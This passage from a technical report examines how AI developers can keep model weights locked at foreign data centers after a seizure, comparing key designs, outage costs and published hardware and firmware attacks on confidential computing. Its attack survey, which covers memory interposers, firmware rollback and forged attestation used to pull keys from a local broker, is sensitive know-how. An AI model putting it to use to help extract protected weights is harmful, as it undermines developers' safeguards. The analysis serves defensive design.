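This gives the same result as an overseas key service in a seizure and fails in the same outages, but it protects better against theft. A dishonest administrator at the overseas service who copied *B* would still need *A* from the site, whereas an ordinary key service holds everything needed to unwrap the weight key.

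A two-of-three scheme is less fragile. The developer picks a random number *r* and a prime *p* larger than any possible key, and computes three shares:

share *i* = *K* + *r* × *i* (mod *p*), for *i* = 1, 2, 3.

"Mod *p*" means taking the remainder after dividing by *p*. With *K* = 42, *r* = 15 and *p* = 101, the shares are 57, 72 and 87. Anyone with the first two can subtract them to find *r* = 15 and then compute *K* = 57 − 15 = 42. Any other pair works too. Someone with only the first share can't rule out any value of *K*, because for each value some *r* would give a share of 57.

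Suppose a broker at the site holds the first share, one in the developer's home country holds the second, and one in another country holds the third. A server can start as long as the site can reach either remote broker. If each remote connection is down 1 percent of the time and the two fail independently, both are down 0.01 percent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year, compared with 88 hours for a single connection. Real connections often share cables, so the improvement would be smaller.

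The developer gives up some control in return, because either foreign broker is enough to restart the site, so both must refuse after a seizure. If a partner company runs the broker in the third country, the developer should agree with it in advance on how quickly it must stop releasing its share, and find out whether the host government could put pressure on it.

If recovering the key takes *k* shares, the site can restart alone when the occupier can get at least *k* of them inside the country.

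| Where the shares are | Needed | Inside the host country | Site can restart alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at the site, one abroad | 2 | 1 | No |
| One at the site, two in different foreign countries | 2 | 1 | No |
| Two at different sites in the host country, one abroad | 2 | 2 | Yes, if the occupier can reach both |
| One at the site, one abroad, one on a card in the site's safe | 2 | 2 | Yes |

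The last arrangement is easy to create by accident. After a long outage, somebody will suggest keeping a spare share nearby for emergencies. Once that share is in a nearby safe, an occupier can complete the key by opening the safe. The model VM can also undo the split by sealing the combined key to its own processor to speed up the next restart. The site can then restart the model without any of the shares.

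### The renewal rule in OPAQUE's manifest

OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard in September 2026 that includes a limit of this kind. Under its Weight Custody Manifest, a signed policy travels with the encrypted weights and lists the software and hardware that may unlock them. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the developer can also withdraw access later if the agreed conditions change.

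Withdrawing access wouldn't affect a site that the occupier has disconnected, but another rule in the standard could. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The software that runs the model has to renew its permission at a set interval. If it misses a renewal, it must stop answering prompts and erase its key. This offline limit is similar in effect to Google's 30-minute heartbeat, except that each deployment configures its own interval. A site could follow the rule with an interval of one hour or 90 days, and the longer interval would give an occupier much more time.

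The renewal interval matters little unless the renewals come from outside the building. In Siddique's account, the model's developer and a "custodian" both sign the policy, and the custodian runs the service that releases the key. If the custodian is the host, and the same service handles renewals on site, the model software can keep renewing after the links are cut. A developer worried about seizure should keep that service outside the host country, or at least require the service itself to renew with someone outside the country.

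Siddique also leaves whoever deploys the standard to connect the rule to the program that answers prompts and to supply "a suitable time source". On a seized server, that means something like the protected cycle counters, because the occupier controls the host's clock. He adds that a change of state in OPAQUE's Python code doesn't prove that a production system has wiped the key from its memory.

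The public tests don't settle whether the limit would hold. The reference software passes all 91 of the standard's checks, some of which cover the custody of weights while the model runs. But Pogorelec notes that the checks use synthetic evidence and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs, and that the public demonstration runs in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key. OPAQUE has separately run the key-release exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers, which is good evidence that the release step works on real chips. A developer would still have to cut the connection to a running server and wait out the interval to find out whether the model stops when its renewals stop.

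## What physical possession of the hardware adds

An occupier with the servers, a small laboratory and time may be able to read the weights. That would be worse for the developer than having the model keep running inside its enclaves. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken the memory protection of Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing $1,000 or less. The danger is greatest at a site with a sealed key or a local broker, because the occupier can try again after every failure. If the key comes from abroad, the occupier has to turn a server off to install the devices these attacks use, and a server that is off has no key to extract.

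### Devices between the processor and its memory

The processor encrypts a confidential VM's data before writing it to memory. An attacker can insert a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its motherboard slot to record the encrypted traffic or interfere with it.

Recording helps an attacker because current server chips always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains. The attacker can gradually learn which ciphertext stands for which value. Intel's older enclaves for PCs used stronger encryption, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that switching to the weaker kind raised the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

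An attacker who can interfere with memory traffic can also make the processor accept old data, because the processor can't tell whether the data it reads back is the latest version. This is a rollback attack on memory instead of on a disk.

Researchers have published four such attacks since the autumn of 2025.

| Attack | Chips and memory type | Equipment cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Under €50 | Corruption and replay of protected memory |
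| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, DDR4 | At most $1,000 | Theft of an attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Theft of Intel attestation keys and of signing keys inside an AMD VM |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | $159 in parts | Access to a TDX VM's memory, and forged TDX measurements |

KU Leuven, one of the universities that developed Battering RAM, is the source for the price of the attack's device. Keysight (2025), which makes test equipment, puts the devices for the two DDR4 attacks at $50 to $1,000. According to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, WireTap's developers used second-hand electronics and extracted the key within 45 minutes.

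TEE.fail matters more for AI servers because it works on newer memory and on TDX, which protects whole VMs. Chuang and colleagues took the attestation key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, which let them sign reports for software running without any protection. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU check by presenting the attestation of a GPU in another computer, so checking the GPU's attestation may not stop someone who can already forge the processor's. The attack takes about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. An occupier would need much longer to build and tune the equipment the first time.

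*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that an attacker can install in minutes. Earlier DDR5 devices had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice, but this one runs at full speed. On TDX, the researchers read another VM's memory and gave a VM of their own the measurement of a trusted one. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) notes that they read the other VM's memory only in TDX's default memory mode. The forged measurement also works in the optional, stricter mode. The researchers have published the designs, and they list government-compelled access among the ways an attacker could reach a server.

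### Attacks that don't need an interposer

On some AMD servers, the occupier may not have to open the machine. XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents a software-only attack that lets a malicious host read and change a confidential VM's memory or forge valid attestation reports.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how to extract the root secret from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, also using only software. AMD derives each chip's attestation key from that secret and the firmware version, so that a chip running old, flawed firmware can't sign as though it had the new version. Shen and Qin loaded old firmware, used its flaws to recover the root secret, and could then forge attestation reports for any firmware version. A developer therefore can't protect a Milan server by updating its firmware before a seizure, because the occupier can put the old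 version back.

AMD had a similar problem with an earlier generation. In *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) extracted attestation keys from AMD's Naples processors. AMD had already fixed the firmware, but the chips still accepted older versions.

### What the manufacturers exclude

Intel and AMD don't dispute these physical attacks, but they say their products were never meant to stop them. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) treats physical attacks of this type as out of scope and says the research covers newer chips, including fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. NVIDIA excludes both physical attacks and side channels, which are leaks through things like timing or power use, from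 the threats its reference design covers.

AMD has made at least one exception, releasing fixes for a flaw that it also considers outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes the flaw, which could let someone with physical access run their own code on the chip's security processor. The fixes cover the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series. At a seized site, the fixes help only if the occupier can't go back to the old firmware.

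The memory attacks are harder to fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel says it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so servers already in a foreign data center will probably stay vulnerable for as long as they run.

The manufacturers' position makes some sense for an ordinary cloud, where guards and locked doors keep strangers away from the servers. *TEE Anchor* also relies on guarded data centers to resist these attacks better. That protection is lost after a seizure, because the guards then work for the occupier.

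It also conflicts with RAND's advice for the most dangerous models. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the RAND report requires enclaves at its top two security levels to include protections against physical attacks. Intel and AMD say their current enclaves don't provide them.

### Sealed keys on a server that is off

A sealed server contains everything it needs to decrypt the weights, even when it is off. The occupier can take it to a laboratory and attack it there in two ways.

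An attacker who has the machine can try to extract the chip's root secret, from which the processor computes the sealing key. On AMD processors, the sealing key normally comes from the same secret as the attestation key. Someone with the root secret that Shen and Qin extracted could therefore probably compute the sealing key, open the 60-byte file on any computer and decrypt the weights. Shen and Qin forged attestation reports but didn't try to open sealed files.

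The attacker can also let the server unseal the key. He installs an interposer while the machine is off, then starts the approved image, and the VM puts the weight key into memory that he can now attack. Chuang and colleagues did something similar to Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all keep the same master key in their enclaves. They extracted a private key directly from one machine's enclave and used it to get the master key, without needing the machine's attestation key.

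The occupier can afford many failures because every server at the site has the same weights. Suppose an attempt works only 5 percent of the time and destroys the server whenever it fails. With 100 servers, his chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4 percent.

In practice the occupier would also learn from each failure, and most failures would only crash the server. Sealing the key to the exact program doesn't help against either attack, because he computes the key himself in the first and runs the exact program in the second.

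### Forged attestation and the local broker

The occupier can get the weight key from a local broker without touching the machine the broker runs on. He extracts the attestation key from one of the other servers and uses it to sign a report stating that the approved image is running there. The report includes his own public key. The signature and measurement pass the broker's checks, so the broker encrypts the weight key with his public key and sends it to him. He can then decrypt the weights on any computer.

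While the links are up, someone abroad might notice that a server requested a key when it was supposed to be off for repairs. The manufacturer can also revoke a stolen key's certificate, and Buhren and colleagues reported their extracted keys to AMD so that it could do this. After the cut-off, nobody abroad sees the broker's log, and the broker receives an updated revocation list only if the occupier lets it through.

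Most of the limits that a developer can put on a broker don't help here:

- A list of approved processors keeps out new servers, but the occupier can steal the key of a processor that is on the list. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists for processors in places known to be secure, which a seized building no longer is.
- A quota of 100 releases is 99 more than he needs.
- Keeping the key only in memory doesn't stop him, because the broker can stay on, untouched, while he experiments on other servers.
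- A timer that erases the key after 14 days works only if he needs longer than that to forge a report. A well-prepared occupier may not.

Splitting the key between countries helps. An attacker who forges an attestation report gets the local share, but the service abroad can refuse to release the other one.

The local broker is therefore probably the riskiest of the three designs if the occupier has a laboratory. He can get the key from a broker by forging the identity of any approved server, whereas to get a sealed key he has to break into a server that has it. On some AMD machines, he can forge the identity with software alone.

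### Keys fetched from abroad

At a site that gets its key from abroad, a forged report can't obtain the key after the cut-off because nobody answers it. Servers that are off hold only the encrypted weight file and the wrapped key, so the occupier can attack only the servers that have stayed on since the cut-off.

Those are difficult targets. An attacker can't change a memory module in an ordinary server while it is running, so he has to switch the server off to install an interposer. The VM then loses the weight key and can't get it back. Loading old firmware also requires a restart. The readable weights are in the GPUs' memory, and in data-center GPUs that memory is inside the same package as the processor, with no slot for an interposer.

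A state laboratory may have unpublished methods, and some attacks work on a running VM. Shen and Qin cite research in which an attacker who controls the hypervisor infers secrets from changes in a VM's encrypted memory. AMD's newest processors prevent the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext. If the approved software erases the weight key and any spare copy of the weights after loading, such an attack can recover less.

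Running servers are much easier targets if the image lets them pass weights to other machines. Buhren and colleagues proposed attacks that use an extracted key to expose a VM's memory in readable form, and the key can come from a machine other than the one under attack. Similarly, if a running server sends its weights to any machine that passes attestation, the occupier can use an extracted key to forge a report and receive them. This is another reason for the approved image to forbid live migration and copying between servers.

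The bigger weakness is that a host can prepare before the cut-off. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally until someone flips a switch, according to its designers (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). A host could install such a device during routine maintenance and let the server fetch its key from abroad as usual. It could also send the overseas service a forged report while that service still answers. In either case the host may have the weights before the developer knows of any seizure. The developer could make this harder by having its own staff inspect the memory slots after maintenance and by refusing keys to servers that the host has opened without notice.

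### Tamper-responding security modules

A tamper-responding hardware security module erases its keys when it detects an attack. A typical one surrounds its circuits with a mesh of fine wires and has sensors for unusual temperatures and voltages. A battery keeps the mesh and sensors running when the module is unplugged. If an attacker drills through the mesh, the module wipes its memory before they reach the chips. It protects keys from someone with laboratory equipment much better than a server processor does.

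But the occupier can get the weight key without opening the module. If he forges a report, the broker accepts it and has the module unwrap the key, as it would for any approved server, and no sensor detects anything wrong. Even when the request is legitimate, the key has to leave the module and enter the memory of an ordinary server, where an interposer may expose it.

A module is more useful for protecting things that never have to leave it, such as a release counter, a clock or the wrapping keys for other sites.

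Nobody sells an eight-GPU AI server with the same protection, and one would be hard to build because such a machine needs a lot of air or coolant flowing through it. AMD does sell physical protection for other uses. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* carries AMD's November 2026 announcement of tamper-resistant Versal devices, a separate product line from its EPYC server processors.

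### Encrypted weights kept for later

Whatever the design, the occupier can keep the encrypted weight file for years and wait for a way to open it. He is more likely to get the key from somewhere else than to break the file's cipher, because no known method comes close to recovering a random 256-bit key, even with a quantum computer.

Someone who seizes the hardware might still get the key from the developer's own key service. The developer can prevent this by using a different weight key and wrapping key at every site and, after a seizure, deleting its copies of both keys for that site, including any backups. The wrapped key in the seized building then becomes useless, while the developer still has the original weights at home. At a site with a sealed key or a local broker, copies would remain in the building.

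Recorded key releases are another source of the weight key, because each one contains a copy encrypted for a VM that no longer exists. If the encryption relies on RSA or elliptic curves, as most systems long did, a large quantum computer could one day recover the VM's private key from the recorded public key. The developer can prevent this with a key exchange designed to resist quantum computers, such as ML-KEM, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2024. The developer has to use it from the first release, because they can't re-encrypt a message the host has already recorded.

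With sealed keys, the occupier can also store a few servers with their disks and wait for researchers to publish a better attack on the servers' processor. For processors already on the market, that wait has recently been closer to one year than to ten. The difference is important because the weights lose value as newer models appear, and an attack that took ten years to arrive might not matter much.

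## What outages cost, and why host countries want the key at home

A site that fetches its key from abroad loses little when its foreign link fails for a few days, because few servers restart in that time. If the power also fails while the link is down, the whole site stays down until the link returns. Host countries also worry that a developer able to withhold the key after a seizure could withhold it during a trade dispute. Keeping the key in the country solves both problems for the host, but it would also let an occupier restart the site without a key from abroad.

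### Three days without a link

Take a site with 1,000 servers that each restart about once every 264 days, the main estimate used earlier. When the foreign link fails, every server that restarts has to wait for its key. After *t* days, the number waiting is about

1,000 × (1 − e^(−*t*/264)).

After three days, 11 servers are down. Some of them went down only hours before the link came back, so the site loses about 17 server-days of work out of 3,000. At a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the lost work is worth about $10,000.

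| Length of the link failure | Servers waiting at the end | Share of work lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 11 | 0.6% |
| 30 days | 107 | 5.5% |
| 150 days | 433 | 24% |

A power cut while the link is down makes this far worse. If the whole site loses power for even a minute, all 1,000 servers lose the key, and none can restart until the link returns. If the power fails at a random moment in the three days, the wait averages a day and a half, and the site loses about 1,500 server-days, worth some $860,000. That figure understates the harm because the service stops completely, rather than slowing slightly as it would if it lost 1 percent of its servers.

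The risk of a blackout during a link failure depends on whether the two have a common cause. If the site loses all power once every ten years, independently of its link failures, the chance of a blackout during any given three-day link failure is about 0.08 percent, which adds only about one server-day to the expected loss of 17. Blackouts account for most of the expected loss once that chance exceeds about 1 percent. In a dangerous region it could easily be higher, because an earthquake or a missile attack can damage the power supply and the cables together.

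The host can deal with ordinary restarts without a local key by keeping spare servers switched on with the weights already loaded. For the 1,000-server site, 17 spares would be enough in about 96 percent of three-day link failures. But the spares lose their keys in a blackout, like the other servers. A sealed key or a memory-only broker with its own battery lets the site recover from a blackout too. That ability is the best technical argument for keeping a key on site.

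### Backup links and key services in other countries

Key releases need very little bandwidth. Even at a generous 100 kilobytes per server for the evidence, certificates and reply, 1,000 servers need only 100 megabytes, which a 10-megabit-per-second satellite link can carry in about 80 seconds. The site can therefore restart over a link far too slow for its ordinary traffic. Hilotin, in *Starlink vs submarine cables*, describes satellite internet as a vital backup when undersea cables break. Users inside the host country can meanwhile reach the model over domestic networks.

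A backup link is useful only if it doesn't fail together with the main one. Two cables that enter the building through the same duct aren't much better than one, and a satellite terminal needs its own power supply. An attacker may jam the satellite signal in a war, and the host government may refuse to license the terminal.

Running key services in several countries protects against failures at the developer's end, such as a software bug or an expired certificate. With a single service, such a failure would block restarts at all the developer's sites. But extra services don't help a site that has lost all its links. Each one is also another place where a thief could steal the wrapping key, unless the developer splits it.

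If an outage lasts for weeks, the developer could fly in an employee with a portable key server to restart the site and then take it home. That would be slow, and impossible if the airports are closed, but the employee could see who is running the building before releasing any keys.

### Cut cables

Undersea cables fail about 200 times a year worldwide, mostly because of anchors and fishing, according to *Navigating Hostile Waters* (Mauldin, 2026), an analysis for the telecommunications research firm TeleGeography. Repairs in dangerous waters can take months. In 2024, a ship damaged by Yemen's Houthi rebels dragged its anchor across the Red Sea floor and damaged three cables, which took six months to repair. Four more Red Sea cables failed in September 2025. Three took five months to repair, and the fourth was still out of service in March 2026.

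A data center is rarely offline for as long as a cable is broken. In June 2026, Syria's state telecom company reported sabotage of its cable to Egypt and rerouted traffic through another cable to Cyprus. Capacity was back to normal two days after the announcement, according to Arab News' *Syria restores internet traffic via Tartus-Alexandria cable after ‘sabotage’* (2026). Cable faults slowed Pakistan's internet that November, according to Combs' *Pakistan internet problems related to subsea cable faults, telecoms authority says* (2026). A slow connection annoys users but is still good enough for releasing keys, so cable faults alone are a weak reason to keep a key on site.

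The Persian Gulf is a harder case. Two Iranian security officials told Reuters that Iran has plans to cut undersea cables there and prevent their repair if the United States and Israel resume their strikes, according to Ynet's *Iran plans to cut Gulf internet cables and block repairs* (2026). The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026) reports that Iran has also warned it could hit US-linked data centers and AI facilities. If Iran did both, a site could lose its power and its undersea links in the same week.

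Repairs would be difficult even after the fighting stopped. Fewer than 20 ships worldwide only repair cables, and a repair can keep a ship in one place for days, according to Scientific American. Mauldin found that only one of the regional repair company's five ships was inside the Gulf in March. In May, the maritime data firm Windward said that Alcatel Submarine Networks, a large cable installer, had paused all its repairs in the region, though Alcatel hadn't confirmed this to The National (2026).

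Even so, the Gulf states have other routes. Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar have land connections to Saudi Arabia, and most of the UAE's undersea cables come ashore at Fujairah, outside the Strait of Hormuz. Mauldin warns that the land routes may not have room for all the traffic from the sea cables. That would seriously disrupt banks and video calls, but the messages that carry the key are tiny, and an operator can give them priority. A Gulf site that fetches its key from abroad would probably be cut off completely only if an attacker also hit the land routes or a government blocked them.

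### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

The 2026 attacks damaged data centers more than cables. On March 1, during Iranian missile and drone attacks on the UAE, objects struck an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data center there and started a fire. About 60 AWS services went down, according to 404 Media. *AWS UAE hit by AZ Outage after Objects Strike Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that the fire department then shut off both the mains power and the generators. Without generators, the data center lost its usual protection against a cold start.

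By the next day, two of the three AWS zones in the UAE were down. AWS said that customers couldn't start new virtual machines anywhere in the region, but that machines already running in the third zone should be unaffected (MEED, *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities*). AWS later confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a facility in Bahrain (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026).

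On April 30, AWS expected the recovery to take several more months, and 37 of its services in the UAE were still disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). AWS had also stopped billing customers in the region. In September, more than six months after the first strike, its status page still listed disruptions, according to The Straits Times.

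A local key would not have helped servers ruined by fire and water. It could have helped a model in an undamaged building that had lost power, but only if that building had also lost every link abroad. Nearby services can also fail. Machines in the third AWS zone couldn't start after the strikes on the other two, and a model site whose only key broker was in one of the damaged buildings would have had the same problem. A host that wants brokers for wartime needs them in several buildings.

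The strongest argument for a local key is that some customers can't move their work abroad during an outage. AWS told its customers to move to other regions, but many banks, hospitals and government agencies cannot legally take their data out of the country. They had to wait, according to Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. If such a customer depends on an AI model, it can't use a copy running in Frankfurt and needs the servers in its own country to restart.

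The UAE seems to have concluded that it should spread out its data centers. It had planned a single 26-square-kilometer, 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, but four people familiar with the project told Reuters it would now probably become a network of sites across the country, according to The Straits Times. Officials were also considering underground buildings, air defenses and extra backup power. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going as planned.

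Spreading servers across several sites limits the outages that come from fetching keys from abroad. If the 1,000 servers are split evenly among ten sites, a local blackout during a link failure stops 100 of them instead of all 1,000. With local brokers, spreading the servers out also helps an occupier who controls the whole country. A broker still running at one site can unlock the servers at the other nine after their blackouts, unless the developer limits each broker to its own building.

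### A foreign company's off switch

Host countries also have reasons beyond outages to want the key at home. The Straits Times cites Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, as saying that the first phase of the UAE campus will have enough capacity to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced AI models. If those agencies come to rely on a model that needs a key from abroad, a foreign company can stop much of the government's work by refusing to send the key.

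The company might be forced to do this against its will, because its own government could order it to stop serving the host country as part of sanctions or a trade dispute. It could also go bankrupt, or threaten to withhold keys while negotiating a higher price. A host faces all of these risks even if it keeps every promise in its contract.

Cloud companies sell products meant to address this fear. *Google expands on-premises AI for sovereign data needs* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Google lists dependence on foreign infrastructure providers and geopolitical disruption among the main risks its customers consider. Google has an interest in stressing these risks, since it offers a system that it says it can't shut down remotely.

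The developer can reply that closing the key service would shut the servers down only slowly. As estimated earlier, about half would still be running after six months, so the host would have time to negotiate or to move to another model. This reply holds only while the power stays on, and it fails if the developer also makes running servers stop when they lose contact, as Google does after 30 minutes with its connected version of Gemini.

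The developer can also give up some of its discretion by letting a partner in a third country run the key service under published rules, with an arbitrator to settle disputes. The host can protect itself too, by keeping an open-weight model on the same site for essential services. That model may be weaker, but nobody abroad can withdraw it. Google's on-premises platform already supports both Gemini and open models (Sambi, 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*).

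These measures make a sudden shutdown less likely, but somebody outside the country can still refuse to release the key. The developer needs that power in case of a seizure and can't promise to give it up. For an ordinary commercial chatbot, the host should probably accept this. For hospitals or emergency services, the host's objection seems justified, and an open model is the safer choice unless the developer will leave a key in the country.

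### Gemini without a connection

Some developers already let their best models run without a connection to the developer. Google offers an air-gapped version of Gemini, with no link to Google or the public internet. Its early users include several Singaporean government agencies, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google added a search tool that lets defense and intelligence users query their own text, audio and video.

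Google designed the air-gapped platform to stay disconnected "in perpetuity" and can't remotely access or shut down what customers run on it, according to Google Cloud's *Delivering a secure, open, and sovereign digital world*. Customers can operate the platform themselves or hire another company to run it. This design answers the host's objection about as fully as a developer can, but it also means Google can't send a stop command if the site is seized.

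Google Cloud Dedicated is a separate product, a copy of Google's cloud that a local company runs. Google Cloud says this local partner has exclusive control over "all cryptographic roots of trust", the keys on which the system's other security depends. *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026) reports that the partner can run the system for up to 12 months with no connection to Google's servers and can block updates. Google plans to offer Gemini there but hasn't announced a date or said whether the partner would also control the key for Gemini's weights, which would determine whether Google could ever withhold that key.

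The most detailed public account of a disconnected Gemini server comes from Dave Driggers, chief executive of Cirrascale, which resells it. The server is a Dell machine with eight NVIDIA GPUs. Driggers told VentureBeat (*Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, 2026) that the model exists only in volatile memory: "As soon as the power is off, the model is gone." If someone tampers with the confidential computing protections, he said, the server shuts down and records the violation, and the customer has to send the machine back.

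Driggers didn't explain how a disconnected machine gets the model or its key back after a power cut, and Google, Dell and Cirrascale don't appear to have published an explanation. There are two likely ways it could work.

- **The machine restarts by itself.** This would require an encrypted copy of the weights on site and a key that is either sealed to the machine or held by a local key service. Driggers's statement would then apply only to the readable weights. An occupier could restart the machine too.
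- **Someone has to bring the model or the key back.** Driggers described something similar for new versions of Gemini, which arrive over a temporary private connection or on a replacement server. An occupier would lose the model at the first power cut, but so would an ordinary customer, until help arrived.

The evidence weakly suggests that the machine restarts by itself. Google tells customers they can run the air-gapped platform indefinitely, an unlikely promise if every power cut required a visit. Dell's *Choice Without Compromise* mentions that its Gemini servers use attestation, and if a server has no outside connection, either something in the building or a visiting technician has to check that attestation. But these are general descriptions of the platform, and Gemini may have stricter rules than the platform's other software.

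The tamper response doesn't settle the matter either. An occupier who simply keeps using the machine as intended never triggers it.

Other developers are following, including SpaceXAI, which plans to offer its latest models on customers' premises, also with NVIDIA's confidential computing, according to Tech Edition's *Dell and NVIDIA build out on-premises stack for enterprise AI agents*. More governments will probably expect a disconnected option, and a developer that insists on releasing every key from abroad may lose contracts to one that doesn't.

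### Why a rule for outages also works for an occupier

A compromise would be the timer described earlier, which lets a local broker release the key for up to *D* days after the developer's last message. With *D* = 30, the site can keep operating through a month-long link failure and restart after any blackouts during it, provided the broker doesn't lose its key.

If an occupier seizes the site but leaves the hardware and software alone, and the developer's messages stop, the broker has the same inputs as in an ordinary outage: its own measurement, the servers' attestation reports and the time since the last message. It therefore makes the same decision and releases the key for 30 days. This holds for any rule that runs inside the site. If the rule permits restarts during an outage of length *D*, it also permits them for at least *D* after a seizure, unless the site has an input that distinguishes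 a seizure from an outage.

The occupier often has longer than *D*. If a ministry quietly takes over the operator and the developer takes two weeks to notice, the developer's messages keep resetting the 30-day limit during those two weeks, so the occupier can restart servers for 44 days in total. Servers that are running when the limit expires also keep running unless the approved software stops them. At the main restart rate, half of them would still be answering prompts about seven months after the cut-off.

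The two sides can at least work out what an extra day is worth. Raising *D* by one day helps only in a long outage that would otherwise leave the site unable to restart, and does harm only after a seizure. The extra day is worth having if

(yearly chance of such an outage lasting longer than *D*) × (cost of a day without the model) > (yearly chance of a seizure) × (harm from a day of the occupier's use).

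If the chance of the long outage is 0.5 percent and the chance of a seizure is 1 percent, a longer limit is justified only if a day without the model does more than twice as much harm as a day of the occupier's use. Nobody has reliable figures for any of these quantities. But even if the host and the developer agree on all the probabilities, they will want different limits, because the host bears the losses from the outage and the developer suffers most of the harm from a seizure.

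A host can more easily accept a short *D* if the developer has several ways to reach the site. To renew a local broker's permission, the developer only needs to send a signed message of a few hundred bytes, which could arrive by cable, satellite or shortwave radio, so renewals could continue if a cable were cut. After a seizure, the developer would stop sending on every channel. Each message would need a number so that the occupier couldn't replay an old one. With several independent channels, a limit of a few days might cover nearly every outage not caused by a seizure, whereas a site with one cable might need a limit of months.

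Sensors inside the building are less promising. An occupier has time to deceive them, and real emergencies can look like seizures. After the strike in the UAE, firefighters entered a data center and cut its power, and AWS had to wait for their permission to turn it back on. A door alarm and a power meter would have recorded much the same thing if soldiers had done it.

In a political dispute, the site may be unable to tell an emergency from unauthorized use, because both can describe the same event. If the developer's government orders it to stop serving the host country, the host regards the lost connection as the emergency for which it wanted a local key, while the developer regards any further use of the model as unauthorized. The two sides have to agree before the site opens whether it may restart in that situation, because the choice of *D* will settle the question.

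## Comparing the designs on one seized site and testing a real one

If the power stays on, a seized site that fetches its key from abroad still has about a quarter of its servers running after a year, while a site with sealed keys or several local brokers has nearly all of them running. A single blackout of the whole site stops every server whose key was only in memory or abroad, so a local broker that keeps the key only in memory then leaves the occupier no better off than an overseas key service. A developer can test a real site by disconnecting it and trying to restart it.

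### The five events side by side

Suppose the occupier leaves the hardware and software unchanged, the developer has set no timer or quota, and the approved image doesn't let servers pass weights to one another.

| Design | Server keeps running | VM restarts | Server replaced | Server added | Cold start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key fetched from abroad at every boot | Works | Locked | Locked | Locked | Locked |
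| Split key, with a necessary share abroad | Works | Locked | Locked | Locked | Locked |
| Sealed key on each server | Works | Works | Locked | Locked | Works |
| Memory-only broker | Works | Works | Works if approved | Works if approved | Locked |
| Sealed broker | Works | Works | Works if approved | Works if approved | Works |

"Locked" means the VM starts but doesn't get the weight key. As before, "if approved" covers both the type of server and any list of processors.

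### One site over a year

In this comparison, the seized site has 1,000 eight-GPU servers, each running its own copy of the model. Each server restarts once every 264 days on average, the main estimate from Meta's training data, and restarts are too short to affect the totals. The occupier can buy spare parts and approved servers.

With a key from abroad or a split key, a server is lost at its first restart. The number left after *t* days is

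1,000 × e^(−*t*/264),

which gives 996 after one day, 893 after 30 days and 251 after a year.

With sealed keys, a server drops out only when it loses a processor, which happens at the earlier rate of once per server every 55,300 days. After a year, 1,000 × e^(−365/55,300) ≈ 993 servers are left.

With a single memory-only broker, the earlier formula gives the occupier about 761 servers on average after a year. He has all 1,000 if the broker is still running, and about 500 on average if it has stopped.

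Now suppose the whole site loses power on day 10 and the occupier restores it within hours. The numbers of servers still running are:

| Design | Day 1 | Day 30, steady power | Day 365, steady power | Day 30, after blackout | Day 365, after blackout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key from abroad, or split key | 996 | 893 | 251 | 0 | 0 |
| Sealed key on each server | 1,000 | 999 | 993 | 999 | 993 |
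| One memory-only broker | 1,000 | 997 | 761 | 0 | 0 |
| Three memory-only brokers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Several sealed brokers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With a key from abroad, 963 servers are still running just before the blackout, and it stops all of them. Over the year, the average server works for the occupier for

264 × (1 − e^(−365/264)) ≈ 198 days

with steady power, but for only 264 × (1 − e^(−10/264)) ≈ 9.8 days with the blackout. The blackout therefore costs him about 95 percent of his use of the model.

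The zeros for memory-only brokers assume that none of them has its own battery or generator.

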